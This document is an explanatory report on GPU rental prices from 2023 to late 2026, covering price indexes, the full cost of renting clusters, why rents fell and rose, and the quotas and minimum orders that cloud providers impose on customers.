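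EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, a figure that is harder still to interpret because the article doesn't name the index maker or explain what "implied" means. The price is far above the roughly $5.30 that *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index* listed in mid-2026, though prices may have risen in between. The article's H100 figure, $2.95, is close to other measures, but it puts the H200 at $6.88 after a rise of nearly 15% in a week. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so a price 2.3 times as high is hard to explain by performance alone. Either scarcity or the index's method might explain the gap, so the $9.52 is a poor basis for a budget until the method is known.

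An index can also show no sign of a shortage. SemiAnalysis's H100 composite was $2.82 in January 2026, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March. Over the same three months, the midpoint of its one-year contract range rose by about a third, and from February its on-demand column read "Sold Out". The composite was a reasonably accurate measure of quoted prices, but customers could no longer rent at those prices.

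### A week on 64 H100s

Sixty-four GPUs running for a week use 64 × 168 = 10,752 GPU-hours. The bill depends on which price the customer can get.

| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Bill for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Completed neocloud rentals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $29,500 |
| Median advertised on-demand rate, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $38,000 |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $64,200 |
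| Amazon on-demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $74,000 |
| Microsoft Azure on-demand, October 2026 | $12.29 | $132,100 |

The first two rows are statistics, and no provider has to sell at either price. The cheapest listings may also be too few for an order of this size. Thunder Compute counted nine verified H100 hosts a day on Vast.ai in August and no more than two in November. Two hosts with eight free GPUs each would supply only a quarter of the order.

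The hourly rate rarely covers everything, and what it includes varies by seller. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) is unusually explicit about what its Chinese index measures. The price is for a whole eight-GPU server without a virtual machine, and it includes value-added tax and the electricity the GPUs use. A buyer comparing two quotes needs these details for each.

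**Storage** is often charged separately. At an assumed but plausible rate of $0.10 per gigabyte per month, keeping 50 terabytes for the week adds about $1,200.

**Data transfer** charges depend on the provider and on how much data leaves its cloud. *Published H100 rates span $1.80 to $12.29 per GPU-hour*, Keenable's automated summary of published prices, lists $0.09 per gigabyte for data leaving Amazon's cloud for the internet and no charge at Lambda, Runpod or CoreWeave. Copying 20 terabytes of results out of Amazon would cost about $1,800. Keenable's example of 10 gigabytes an hour for each GPU would add $0.90 to every GPU-hour, or $9,700 to this bill. Few training runs send out that much, but a service that delivers images or video might.

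**Idle time** costs as much as working time. If the customer spends the first 12 hours installing software and copying in data, 768 GPU-hours are billed for that setup, or about $2,100 at $2.74 each.

**Failed machines** can stop the GPUs that still work. If one of the eight nodes breaks down during a training run and the provider takes 12 hours to replace it, the customer loses another $2,100 of rented time. A refund for the broken node alone would return only $263. Such failures are fairly rare on a cluster this small. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per GPU, a 64-GPU cluster would have one about every 33 days. A badly run cluster could do much worse, and customers couldn't tell from the price.

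Suppose the customer rents at $2.74, pays for storage but not data transfer, and loses 12 hours to setup and 12 to a broken node, with no refund. The total is about $30,600 for 9,216 useful GPU-hours. That is $3.32 per useful hour, 21% above the quoted rate. A provider that charged $3.20, included storage and had the cluster working all week would be cheaper per useful hour.

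## Why H100 rents fell from 2023 to 2025 and rose in 2026

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the height of the 2023 shortage and as little as $1 at auction in August 2024. Rents stayed low until the autumn of 2025 and then rose, reaching about $2.95 in late November 2026. The table converts these prices into compute, again assuming that the GPUs run at 40% of peak speed.

| Date | Kind of price | Per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $1 million | Operations for $1 million |
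|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Peak of the shortage | Over $8.00 | Under 125,000 | Under 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 2023 | Usual starting rate | $4.70 | 213,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Early 2024 | Rate at several providers | $2.85 | 351,000 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| August 2024 | Auctions for days or weeks | $1 to $2 | 500,000 to 1 million | 7 to 14 × 10^23 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | 588,000 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
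| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | 426,000 | 6.1 × 10^23 |
| 7 September 2026 | Completed rentals | $3.28 | 305,000 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | 365,000 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 28 November 2026 | "Implied" price, index unnamed | $2.95 | 339,000 | 4.9 × 10^23 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Cheah's October 2024 essay *$2 H100s*, and those for one-year contracts come from SemiAnalysis. 정 (2026) reported Ornn's September price in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, an article for a Korean news site. The last two figures are from EconoTimes.

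The rows mix several kinds of price, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. In less than two years, the GPU-hours $1 million could buy rose from under 125,000 to at least 500,000, if the buyer accepted a small cluster for a few weeks. Prices then rose quickly for one-year contracts, the most consistent series in the table. A dollar spent on one in March 2026 bought 28% less GPU time than it had five months earlier.

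### The 2023 shortage

Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs open models on rented GPUs, and so has a commercial interest in arguing that renting beats buying. Even so, the essay is the fullest account of how the first shortage ended.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the H100 reached customers the following March. Nvidia pitched it as three times as powerful as its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. Start-ups raised large sums by promising to build a better model than OpenAI's, and they needed H100s before their next funding round. Deliveries ran six months late or more. Rents rose from about $4.70 to above $8.

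Owners who had been through the boom and bust in cryptocurrency mining expected prices to fall again. They pushed customers into contracts of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with 50% to 100% paid up front. Many start-ups accepted because a long contract put them at the front of the queue for a new cluster.

At $4.70 an hour, a GPU rented out all year brings in about $41,000. Cheah puts the cost of an installed H100 at $50,000 or more, so the owner would recover it in about 15 months. Cheah also writes that the owner would then collect over $100,000 per GPU per year, which can't be right, because even $8 an hour all year comes to only $70,000.

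### What brought prices down

By early 2024 several providers charged about $2.85. Cheah attributes the fall mainly to two factors that added supply and three that reduced demand for H100s.

Many buyers had ordered H100s during the shortage because they expected the $4.70 rent to last, and the late shipments of 2023 all came into use together. The H200 was also arriving, and the B200 was due soon after.

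Holders of long contracts also began to resell time they no longer needed. Some had finished training their models, while others had changed their plans before their GPUs were delivered. They mostly resold time on clusters of 8 to 64 nodes, through companies such as Runpod, Vast.ai, SF Compute and Together AI.

Resale pushed prices lower than new supply alone could have. Suppose a start-up has a three-year contract for 64 H100s at $4 an hour each and stops needing them after the first year. It owes $4.5 million for the remaining two years whether or not it uses the machines. If it resells the time at $2 an hour, it recovers half of that, and at $1 it recovers a quarter. A company wouldn't buy new GPUs to rent out at $1, because it would never earn back the purchase price. But the start-up has to pay for its contract anyway, so it gains from any rent above the cost of finding a tenant.

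Demand fell as start-ups gave up training their own models. Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 were free to download and good enough for most business uses, and a company could adapt one to its own data. Adapting a model usually takes one node and rarely more than four, while training even a small one from scratch takes 16 or more. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still wanted 16 nodes of H100s at a time, while there were more than 50 clusters of that size. One team can fill several clusters, so these figures give only a rough comparison of demand and supply.

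Meanwhile, the largest developers were moving to their own data centres. Cheah names Meta, xAI and OpenAI (counted as part of Microsoft). Clusters of about a thousand nodes had become too small for their next models. At the larger scale they needed, they also preferred to own the machines, because these count as assets in their accounts, while rent is only an expense. The clusters they stopped using went to the public market.

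Renters who only wanted to run trained models also had cheaper options. By Cheah's figures, Nvidia's L40S offered a third of the H100's performance for a fifth of the price, so the same work cost 40% less. AMD chips, Intel chips and old cryptocurrency-mining GPUs competed for the same customers.

Cheah doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, but prices fell most for small clusters and short rentals, which gives some indication. Cheah expected large clusters with InfiniBand to keep renting for $2.90 or more, because customers who needed them had no alternative. If late shipments had been the whole explanation, large clusters should have become cheap too. The difference is consistent with resellers offering small clusters just as the start-ups that would have rented them lost interest.

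### What an owner had to charge

The same essay calculates how much rent owners need, which helps to judge whether low rents could last. Cheah assumes that an H100 costs $50,000 to install and is always rented during a five-year life, and that its rent gradually halves. On these assumptions, an owner whose rent starts below $1.65 an hour loses money, and one whose rent starts at $2.85 barely beats the stock market.

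The lower figure is easy to check. If the rent falls steadily by half, it averages 75% of its starting level, and five years contain 43,800 hours:

$1.65 × 0.75 × 43,800 = $54,200

An H100 and its share of the server draw nearly a kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $4,400 over five years. Subtracting that leaves $49,800, almost exactly the purchase price.

The upper figure is harder to reproduce. A starting rent of $2.85 brings in $89,200 after electricity. If that money arrives year by year, the return on $50,000 is about 26% a year, but Cheah puts it at just above 10%. Treating all the money as arriving at the end of the fifth year gives about 12%, so the essay may have used that simpler method.

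Cheah calls full occupancy an unreasonable assumption. An owner who rents out only 73% of the hours at $2.85 an hour earns about 10% a year, and needs about $2.25 to break even, compared with $1.65 at full occupancy. Cheah also warns that new clusters priced below $2.25 might be unprofitable. For an ordinary provider with some empty machines, $2.25 is therefore the more useful threshold.

Rents did not follow the smooth decline that Cheah assumed. The table compares that decline with what an owner who started at $2.85 in January 2024 could have charged later.

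| Date | Cheah's assumption | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.35 | $1.70 (one-year contract) |
| March 2026 | $2.23 | $2.35 (one-year contract) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.07 | $2.74 (completed neocloud rentals) |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.04 | $2.95 (unnamed index) |

The assumption was too optimistic for the first two years and too pessimistic for the third. Owners whose backers were willing to wait came out reasonably well, but rents rose too late to help owners who had to repay a loan in 2025.

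The assumed life of five years has held up so far. No H100 has yet been in commercial use for that long, but SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts through 2028, when the earliest machines will be five years old. Before the shortage, financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years. The investor Michael Burry had accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way. A GPU's useful life depends on rents as well as wear. Owners retire a working chip once its rent no longer covers electricity, space and repairs, or once a newer chip would earn more from the same power supply, so high rents keep chips in use for longer.

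Cheah advised readers to rent GPUs rather than buy them. This was sound advice for a company that needed GPUs only in 2025. But a company that needed them for three years, and took short rentals because of that advice, had to renew during a shortage by the second year.

### The low point in 2025

In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 nodes by 44%, from $12.29 to $6.88 per GPU-hour. Microsoft still listed $12.29 in October 2026. Prices at smaller providers had fallen long before Amazon's cut and had been at $2.85 since early 2024. Meanwhile, customers with data and software on Amazon's cloud had kept paying a large premium.

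One-year H100 contracts reached their low of $1.70 in October 2025. An index of short-term prices shows a similar pattern. Feeley (2026) calculates in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that SemiAnalysis's H100 composite fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. On Cheah's assumptions, a new cluster rented at $1.70 could make money only if it was almost never idle.

Demand for H100s held firm, and in many cases strengthened, even as Nvidia delivered Blackwell chips, which do the same work for much less money. SemiAnalysis recalls that most people in the industry expected the new chips to push H100 and H200 rents down considerably further. It attributes the strong demand first to the spread of open models. These models had helped cause the glut in 2024, when start-ups stopped training their own, but by late 2025 enough companies were running them to use up the spare GPUs.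 Cheah had suggested that cheap H100s might have this effect.

### How far prices rose in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract passed $2 per GPU-hour in late January 2026 and rose another 15% to 20% by the second half of February. In March it was $2.35, 38% above October's low. After competing to fill machines in 2025, providers could now choose among customers. They asked for larger advance payments and longer contracts, and set start and end dates to suit their schedules.

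The large neoclouds kept raising prices into the autumn. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by about 10% afterwards, about 38% in total. Nebius raised its prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October, and the increase for on-demand H100s was at the lower end of that range. Between August and October, Amazon raised the price of an H100 in a Capacity Block, its short-term reservation, by 15%.

Short-term H100 prices were less steady. Ornn's index rose 22%, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September. By mid-October, customers were paying neoclouds $2.74. A buyer who signed in early September could pay about a fifth more than one who signed a month earlier or in mid-October.

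Rents for newer chips rose much further. Between 7 September and 23 November, Ornn's figure for an H200 rose 43%, from $4.56 to $6.53, and its figure for a B200 rose 34%, from $6.75 to $9.07. The H100 was slightly cheaper at the end of November than in early September, and its rent fell from about 70% of an H200's to about 45%.

EconoTimes's prices for 28 November, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200, are more credible because Ornn's November figures are similar and come from completed rentals. Memory may explain part of the H200's large premium over the H100. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, so a large trained model fits on fewer H200s. None of the reports tests this explanation.

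The H100's price has become a poor guide to the whole market. It rose only moderately in 2026, while buyers who needed the newest chips saw the price of a B200 climb from $4.95 in late April, according to Ornn's index, to $8.92 in early December.

### What drove the rise

GPU supply responds slowly because a new cluster takes months to order, deliver and install. Until then, the price has to balance demand against the GPUs that already exist. If customers cut their use by e% for each 1% rise in price, then roughly

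price rise = (growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ e

SemiAnalysis describes demand in early 2026 as relatively inelastic, so e is small. If e is 0.5, demand outgrowing supply by 19% is enough to produce the 38% rise in contract prices. For the same reason, a moderate surplus in 2024 was enough to make the price collapse.

Growth in demand is the best-supported explanation. SemiAnalysis dates the acceleration to January and February 2026, when customers took up most of the remaining spare capacity. It attributes the demand to image and video generators such as Seedance and Nano Banana, and above all to AI agents, which call a model at each step of a long task. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion three months later. Old and new chips sold out at the same time, as one would expect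 if customers needed any compute they could get.

SemiAnalysis goes further and argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. The estimate rests largely on the experience of the firm and its contacts, whom it describes as unusually heavy users. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI use kept surging in 2026 while growth in spending slowed sharply. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had lowered the price of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. An economist at Ramp, a business payments company, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest.

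Companies that rent GPUs to sell tokens have smaller margins when token prices fall and rents rise. Suppose a B200 produces 10 million tokens an hour. At the early-September rent of $6.38 an hour, the GPU adds 64 cents to the cost of a million tokens, and at December's $8.92 it adds 89 cents. A company whose token prices fall each month has to get more tokens from each GPU or lose money. Demand from these companies can push rents up for a while, but they can't absorb every increase.

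Higher component prices made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud operators postponed or cancelled clusters as a result. Owners of existing H100s did not have to pay these costs, and they gained because less new capacity arrived to compete with them.

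Roughly, an owner who wants a 10% return over five years needs about $0.30 more per hour for each extra $10,000 that an installed GPU costs. That cost would have to rise by more than $20,000 per GPU to explain the whole $0.65 rise in contract prices, and SemiAnalysis gives no figure for the increase. The timing fits only partly, because memory prices took off in January, after the H100 market had already turned.

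SemiAnalysis also reports that large AI developers were renewing their contracts for old H100 and H200 clusters, some at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. GPUs that smaller customers expected to rent when those contracts expired never came back to the market. In 2024, by contrast, the largest developers were moving out of such clusters. The renewals were how demand from a few big companies affected other customers, more than a separate cause of higher rents. Anthropic and OpenAI needed compute for their own products, which left less for start-ups.

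The last explanation is that lenders stopped financing GPU owners, leaving too few new clusters. Lending did tighten. *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (Reuters, 9 November 2026) reports that banks that had competed for AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from large technology companies. Neoclouds were among the worst affected. In October, Nebius gave up a planned bond issue but got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites *Financial Times* figures showing that AI-related borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Yields on CoreWeave's debt rose above 15%.

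These dates rule out tight credit as the original cause of the rise. Rents had been rising for eight months by June, when borrowing was still plentiful. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) reports that CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment on 10 August. Reuters doesn't connect the lending squeeze with rents either. Feeley's blog post quotes Elon Musk as saying that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with neoclouds in renting out GPUs and had just borrowed $40 billion to buy more, so he had reason to present its rivals as finished.

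Credit is more likely to affect rents in 2027. If a lender refuses a loan in October 2026, a cluster doesn't open the following year. Higher interest also raises the rent that a new cluster must earn. For a $50,000 GPU, a 15% return over five years requires about $0.20 an hour more in rent than a 10% return. In the short run, tighter credit could instead lower rents, because an owner with loan payments due and empty machines may cut prices to find tenants. The squeeze is also only partial, since Nvidia has promised guarantees of up to $118 billion to keep its cloud customers buying, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

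Changes in rents are a risk for lenders. CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average three, so repayment in the last two years depends on what the GPUs can earn then. The prospects for those earnings would have looked poor in October 2025, but they looked excellent a year later. Renters carry some of the same risk, because a customer who prepays part of a contract loses money if the provider fails. Mills cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

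### Price cuts in November

The rise in rents had paused by the end of November 2026. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Cailian Press article reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives Ornn's figures for the decline. By 23 November, the B200's rent was 8.8% below its 8 November high, and the H200's was 16% below its 11 November high. The B300's had fallen 24% since mid-October, to $10.87.

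The same article summarises a SemiAnalysis client note, which said SpaceX had cut the rent of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, roughly what it charged Anthropic and Google for far larger quantities. The premium that small customers had paid for lack of an alternative had largely gone. SpaceX rents mostly on short contracts and expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next chips in 2027, so it has more reason than most to fill its machines early. Musk replied that the company's average price was still rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his explanation that rentals of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Both accounts can be true, and they resemble the split between small and large clusters in 2024.

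Resale has returned as well. Brokers told reporters that some AI start-ups were quietly looking for tenants for servers they had rented but did not need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Its *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. These are the first signs of the mechanism that brought prices down two years earlier.

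Companies that publish GPU price indexes are less worried. In *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report from early December, Ornn's head of markets calls the fall in on-demand prices a one-time dip. The fall followed new limits on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, which freed GPUs that those customers had been renting. Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, guessed that the rules might return about 1 gigawatt of compute to the market, which would be a lot but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300 chips to 50 megawatts, 1 gigawatt would power about 480,000 of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs.

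The dip was small compared with the rise before it. Ornn's B200 price of $8.92 in early December was 40% higher than three months earlier, and SemiAnalysis's measure rose 20% over the same period, from $5.52 to $6.62. 中财网 reports that at current rents a provider recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months. In 2023, H100 owners expected to recover their costs in about 15 months, and returns like that led to the orders that later caused an oversupply. This time many owners will find it harder to borrow the money for new GPUs.

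Anthropic has decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 older GPUs (H200s) from SpaceX, which is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Ornn's price on 23 November was $6.53. A buyer who can wait a few months may therefore get about 30% more compute for the same money, or 200,000 H200-hours for $1 million instead of 153,000, if SpaceX is willing to divide the cluster among smaller tenants.

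## Limits that providers set on customers

A buyer who can pay the going rate may still be unable to get GPUs, because most providers limit how much a customer can use, how little a customer can order, or both. The largest clouds rely on quotas, which cap the computing capacity an account can run at one time. A new customer's quota for top-end GPUs is often zero. Neoclouds and marketplaces rely more on prepayment and minimum orders.

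### Quotas at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon sets its limits in virtual processors, or vCPUs, rather than GPUs. These are shares of the ordinary processor that sits alongside the GPUs in each machine. Each region has a separate quota for each broad family of machines, and the P family includes those with H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, gives a default of 0 for this family, so a new customer can't start any of these machines until Amazon raises the quota. The default used to be higher, at 128 vCPUs according to an older blog post by the consultancy Cloudsoft.

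An eight-GPU B200 node uses 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. A team that wants 64 B200s therefore needs a quota of

8 nodes × 192 vCPUs = 1,536 vCPUs

AWS recommends adding a margin of 10% to 30%, which brings the request to between about 1,700 and 2,000. The old default of 128 would not have covered one such node.

The quota is a crude limit on computing power because it is measured in vCPUs. A quota of 192 vCPUs covers eight B200s in one node, 16 of the much older A100s in two nodes, or 12 H100s in single-GPU machines.

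The customer requests a quota increase on a web page, separately for each region, and describes the intended use. AWS suggests listing the machine types and saying whether they will run at the same time. It usually approves small increases automatically and passes larger ones to support staff, who may grant all, part or none of the request, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*. An increase may take a couple of days to come into effect, but one customer complained in *It is taking ages for AWS to increase my vCPUs quota* of waiting four days.

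AWS advises new customers to use at least 90% of a small quota before asking for more. A customer whose GPU quota is zero can't do this with GPUs, and can only build up a usage record on machines without them.

Google sets its quotas in numbers of GPUs. Each GPU model has a quota in each region, and another quota covers all GPUs in all regions, so a customer who wants 64 H100s needs room for 64 under both. Google offers no standard on-demand quota for the H200, the B200 or the larger systems built on Nvidia's newest chips, so customers who want those must use spot machines, make a reservation or sign a longer commitment. Spot machines can have their own quota, but once a customer requests one, that customer's spot machines can no longer use the standard quota.

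Automated systems decide most requests for higher limits at Google. They consider whether GPUs are available, how long the customer has used Google's cloud, and other factors that Google Cloud keeps secret so that customers can't game the process. Some requests go to human reviewers, who can take a customer's circumstances into account. Google may also ask for payment in advance. Google also limits how many projects a customer may open, and Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* mentions past usage and earlier penalties for abuse as factors in raising that limit.

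Several posts on Google's user forum describe refusals of very small requests. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a developer working on Korean speech software wanted one low-end GPU and expected to spend $35 to $140 a month. The developer's quota was zero, and the web form would accept only a new value "between 0 and 0". In *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, a user asked to go from one GPU to two, was refused instantly and had to contact the sales team, which had not replied. Customers on a free trial can't add GPUs or request an increase, according to the Google rules quoted in *Can't create instances with GPUs*. People who get their quota have little reason to post about it, so the forum doesn't show how common refusals are.

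Like Amazon, Microsoft's Azure measures its limits in vCPUs. It sets one limit for each family of machines and another for all the machines a customer runs in a region. An eight-GPU H100 node uses 96 vCPUs, half as many as Amazon's B200 node, so a customer can't use the same quota figure for both clouds. New accounts usually start with a quota of zero for top-end GPUs. Customers request more through Azure's website, and support staff handle the requests that the system doesn't approve automatically.

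### Why a quota doesn't guarantee a machine

A quota permits a customer to run a machine, but the provider may not have one free. The error message shows whether the customer has reached the quota or the provider has run out of machines. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists Amazon's messages, and Google's guide to failed reservations lists Google's.

| | Quota too small | No machine free |
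|---|---|---|
| Amazon's error | InstanceLimitExceeded | InsufficientInstanceCapacity |
| Google's error | QUOTA_EXCEEDED | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED |
| What may help | Requesting a larger quota | Waiting, ordering fewer machines, or trying another location or type |

A larger quota does not fix the second error. Amazon advises customers to try again after a few minutes or to split the order, such as by asking for five machines three times instead of 15 at once. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* also suggests switching to spot or flex-start, Google's queue for GPUs, because they may draw on different pools of machines.

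This advice works well for jobs that run on separate machines, but less well for a cluster. Suppose a team needs eight H100 nodes on Amazon and finds five. At October's on-demand rate of $6.88 per GPU-hour, it pays $275 an hour to hold 40 GPUs while the job can't start. If it releases them, another customer may take them. Nodes rented one at a time may also be far apart, and requiring Amazon to place them close together makes the capacity error more likely.

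Amazon customers can also reserve on-demand capacity without starting the machines, so that they don't lose it later. But Amazon refuses the reservation if it lacks the capacity or the customer lacks the quota, and reserved machines count against the quota even while unused.

Whether the quota or the supply of GPUs limits a customer more depends on the market. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues found GPUs widely available from more than 100 providers, so the quota was probably the main obstacle for a new customer of a large cloud. In the shortage that SemiAnalysis described a year later, a customer could wait several days for a quota and then find nothing to rent. A shortage may also make a quota harder to get at Google, which considers availability among other criteria.

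### The largest short reservations

Amazon's Capacity Blocks and Google's calendar mode don't count against GPU quotas, but they have limits of their own.

| | Amazon Capacity Blocks | Google calendar mode |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest order | 1 GPU (H100 only) | 8 GPUs |
| Largest order | 64 machines (512 GPUs) | 80 machines (640 GPUs) |
| Longest reservation | 182 days | 90 days |
| How far ahead customers can book or check availability | 8 weeks | 60 days |

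Amazon also limits each organisation to 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs, in Capacity Blocks on any one date. The limit covers all the organisation's accounts together, so opening more accounts doesn't raise it. Amazon warns that it doesn't offer blocks of 64 machines for every machine type and region. Google's limit of 80 machines applies to each request.

Amazon has lengthened these reservations. The maximum was 14 days when it launched Capacity Blocks in November 2023 (AWS, 2023). A year later it was 28 days (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions*, 2024), and it is now 182 days. The largest block has stayed at 64 machines.

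At October's rate of $5.97 per GPU-hour, 512 H100s would cost $13.4 million for 182 days, and the limit of 2,048 GPUs would cost $53.4 million. The customer has to pay the full amount up front. Amazon releases the GPUs if the payment doesn't go through within 12 hours, or by five minutes before the start if that comes sooner, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*.

Under Amazon's quota rules, an account that may not run a single H100 on-demand could book 512 of them, starting in as little as half an hour, if they were free and the payment cleared. Amazon gets the money before the customer gets the machines, which helps explain the difference. Google doesn't charge until the reservation starts, but it controls who can use calendar mode. Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode* tells customers who can't use it that they may not be eligible, and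 refers them to the account or sales team.

### Where self-service ends

The order size at which a buyer has to talk to a salesperson varies, but for reservations the maximum order is a reasonable guide. Amazon allows up to 512 GPUs in one block, and Google allows up to 640 in one request. Customers negotiate for larger orders or longer periods. According to Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, Google's staff draft a reservation for a cluster, and the customer reviews it and submits it for approval. An older version of Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type* allows five business days to review an ordinary future reservation, compared with a minute in calendar mode.

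A new customer renting on demand can reach the self-service limit much sooner. The researcher on a grant reached it at the second GPU.

CoreWeave, a neocloud, deals mainly in negotiated contracts, so most of its customers start with a salesperson. SemiAnalysis found in April 2026 that most large neoclouds wanted customers to commit for at least a year and preferred two or three, and that some no longer sold single nodes. At March's rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour for one-year contracts, one eight-GPU node would cost about $165,000 for the year. Customers on contracts of more than four years were agreeing to prepay over 20%, which had been unusual for such long deals.

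Lambda rents single GPUs on demand, but its 1-Click Clusters require at least 16 GPUs for a week, or 2,688 GPU-hours. SF Compute takes orders only for whole nodes, so a buyer normally has to rent at least eight GPUs, though possibly for a short time.

Runpod and Vast.ai have the lowest barriers. Customers must load credit before renting, but a few dollars are enough to start. Their machines stop when the credit runs out. Runpod has also capped how fast newer accounts can spend. In 2025 the default cap was $80 an hour, which would pay for about 20 H100s at the October 2026 Secure Cloud price of $3.99 per GPU-hour. The same cap would pay for 29 GPUs at $2.69 per GPU-hour, so it allows fewer GPUs as rents rise.

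### Why providers set these limits

One reason for these limits is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft normally bill on-demand customers after they have used the machines, which means the provider is extending them credit. In the forum thread *Increase CPUS_ALL_REGIONS quota*, a user compares a quota to a credit line and suggests that a provider might consider the customer's payment card, the age of the account and whether the customer is a business. This is one user's opinion, but it fits what Google discloses about its criteria and its occasional requests for advance payment.

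Fraud increases the risk. If someone uses a stolen card to rent 64 H100s from Amazon on-demand and the card's owner notices after a week, the unpaid bill is $74,000. With a quota of one node it would be $9,200, and with a quota of zero the thief could not have started. The provider's actual loss is little more than the electricity if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, but in a shortage it also includes the rent an honest customer would have paid.

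Quotas also protect customers. Amazon says they reduce the chance of a large bill from a sudden rise in use, and AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* adds that they prevent customers from accidentally starting more machines than they need. Cloudsoft points out that a low limit also limits the owner's bill if a criminal takes over an account to mine cryptocurrency.

Prepayment removes most of the credit risk, which helps explain why Runpod and Vast.ai can admit customers so easily. Some risk remains because the owner of a stolen card can have the payment reversed after the thief has used the GPUs. Runpod says its cap on newer accounts is meant to prevent fraud.

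The other main reason is scarcity. Google says quotas help ensure fairness and protect other customers from sudden spikes in use. Without them, one customer could take every free GPU in a region. Size limits on short reservations probably serve the same purpose, since Amazon limits Capacity Blocks even though customers pay for them in advance.

### What the limits do about dangerous uses

Providers designed these limits to control credit and stock, and the limits restrain dangerous uses of GPUs only by accident. Neither Amazon nor Google publishes a quota criterion based on what a model will be able to do. Amazon asks customers to describe their intended use, and an employee might refuse a request after an alarming answer, but customers could leave out anything alarming. Google's attention to past abuse comes closest to a safety check, but it can only catch customers whom Google has already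 penalised.

Customers can verify their identity and still be denied a GPU quota. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a student with a paid account and a verified identity who, after 48 hours, was still getting the same automated refusal from Google.

Because of these limits, someone who opens an account at a large cloud provider today to run a harmful job will probably have to wait, and someone at the provider may get the chance to question a large request. An established company that has paid its bills for years faces much less delay, whatever it plans to do. A criminal who takes over such a company's account also gets its quota, at least until someone notices.

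A quota restricts how many GPUs a customer can run at once, but not the total computation. A customer limited to eight GPUs could run them for a year and use 70,080 GPU-hours, as much as 512 GPUs use in just under six days. Customers can also get around quotas by renting from several providers, but GPUs spread across providers are of little use for training one large model, so quotas hinder training more than they hinder running finished models.

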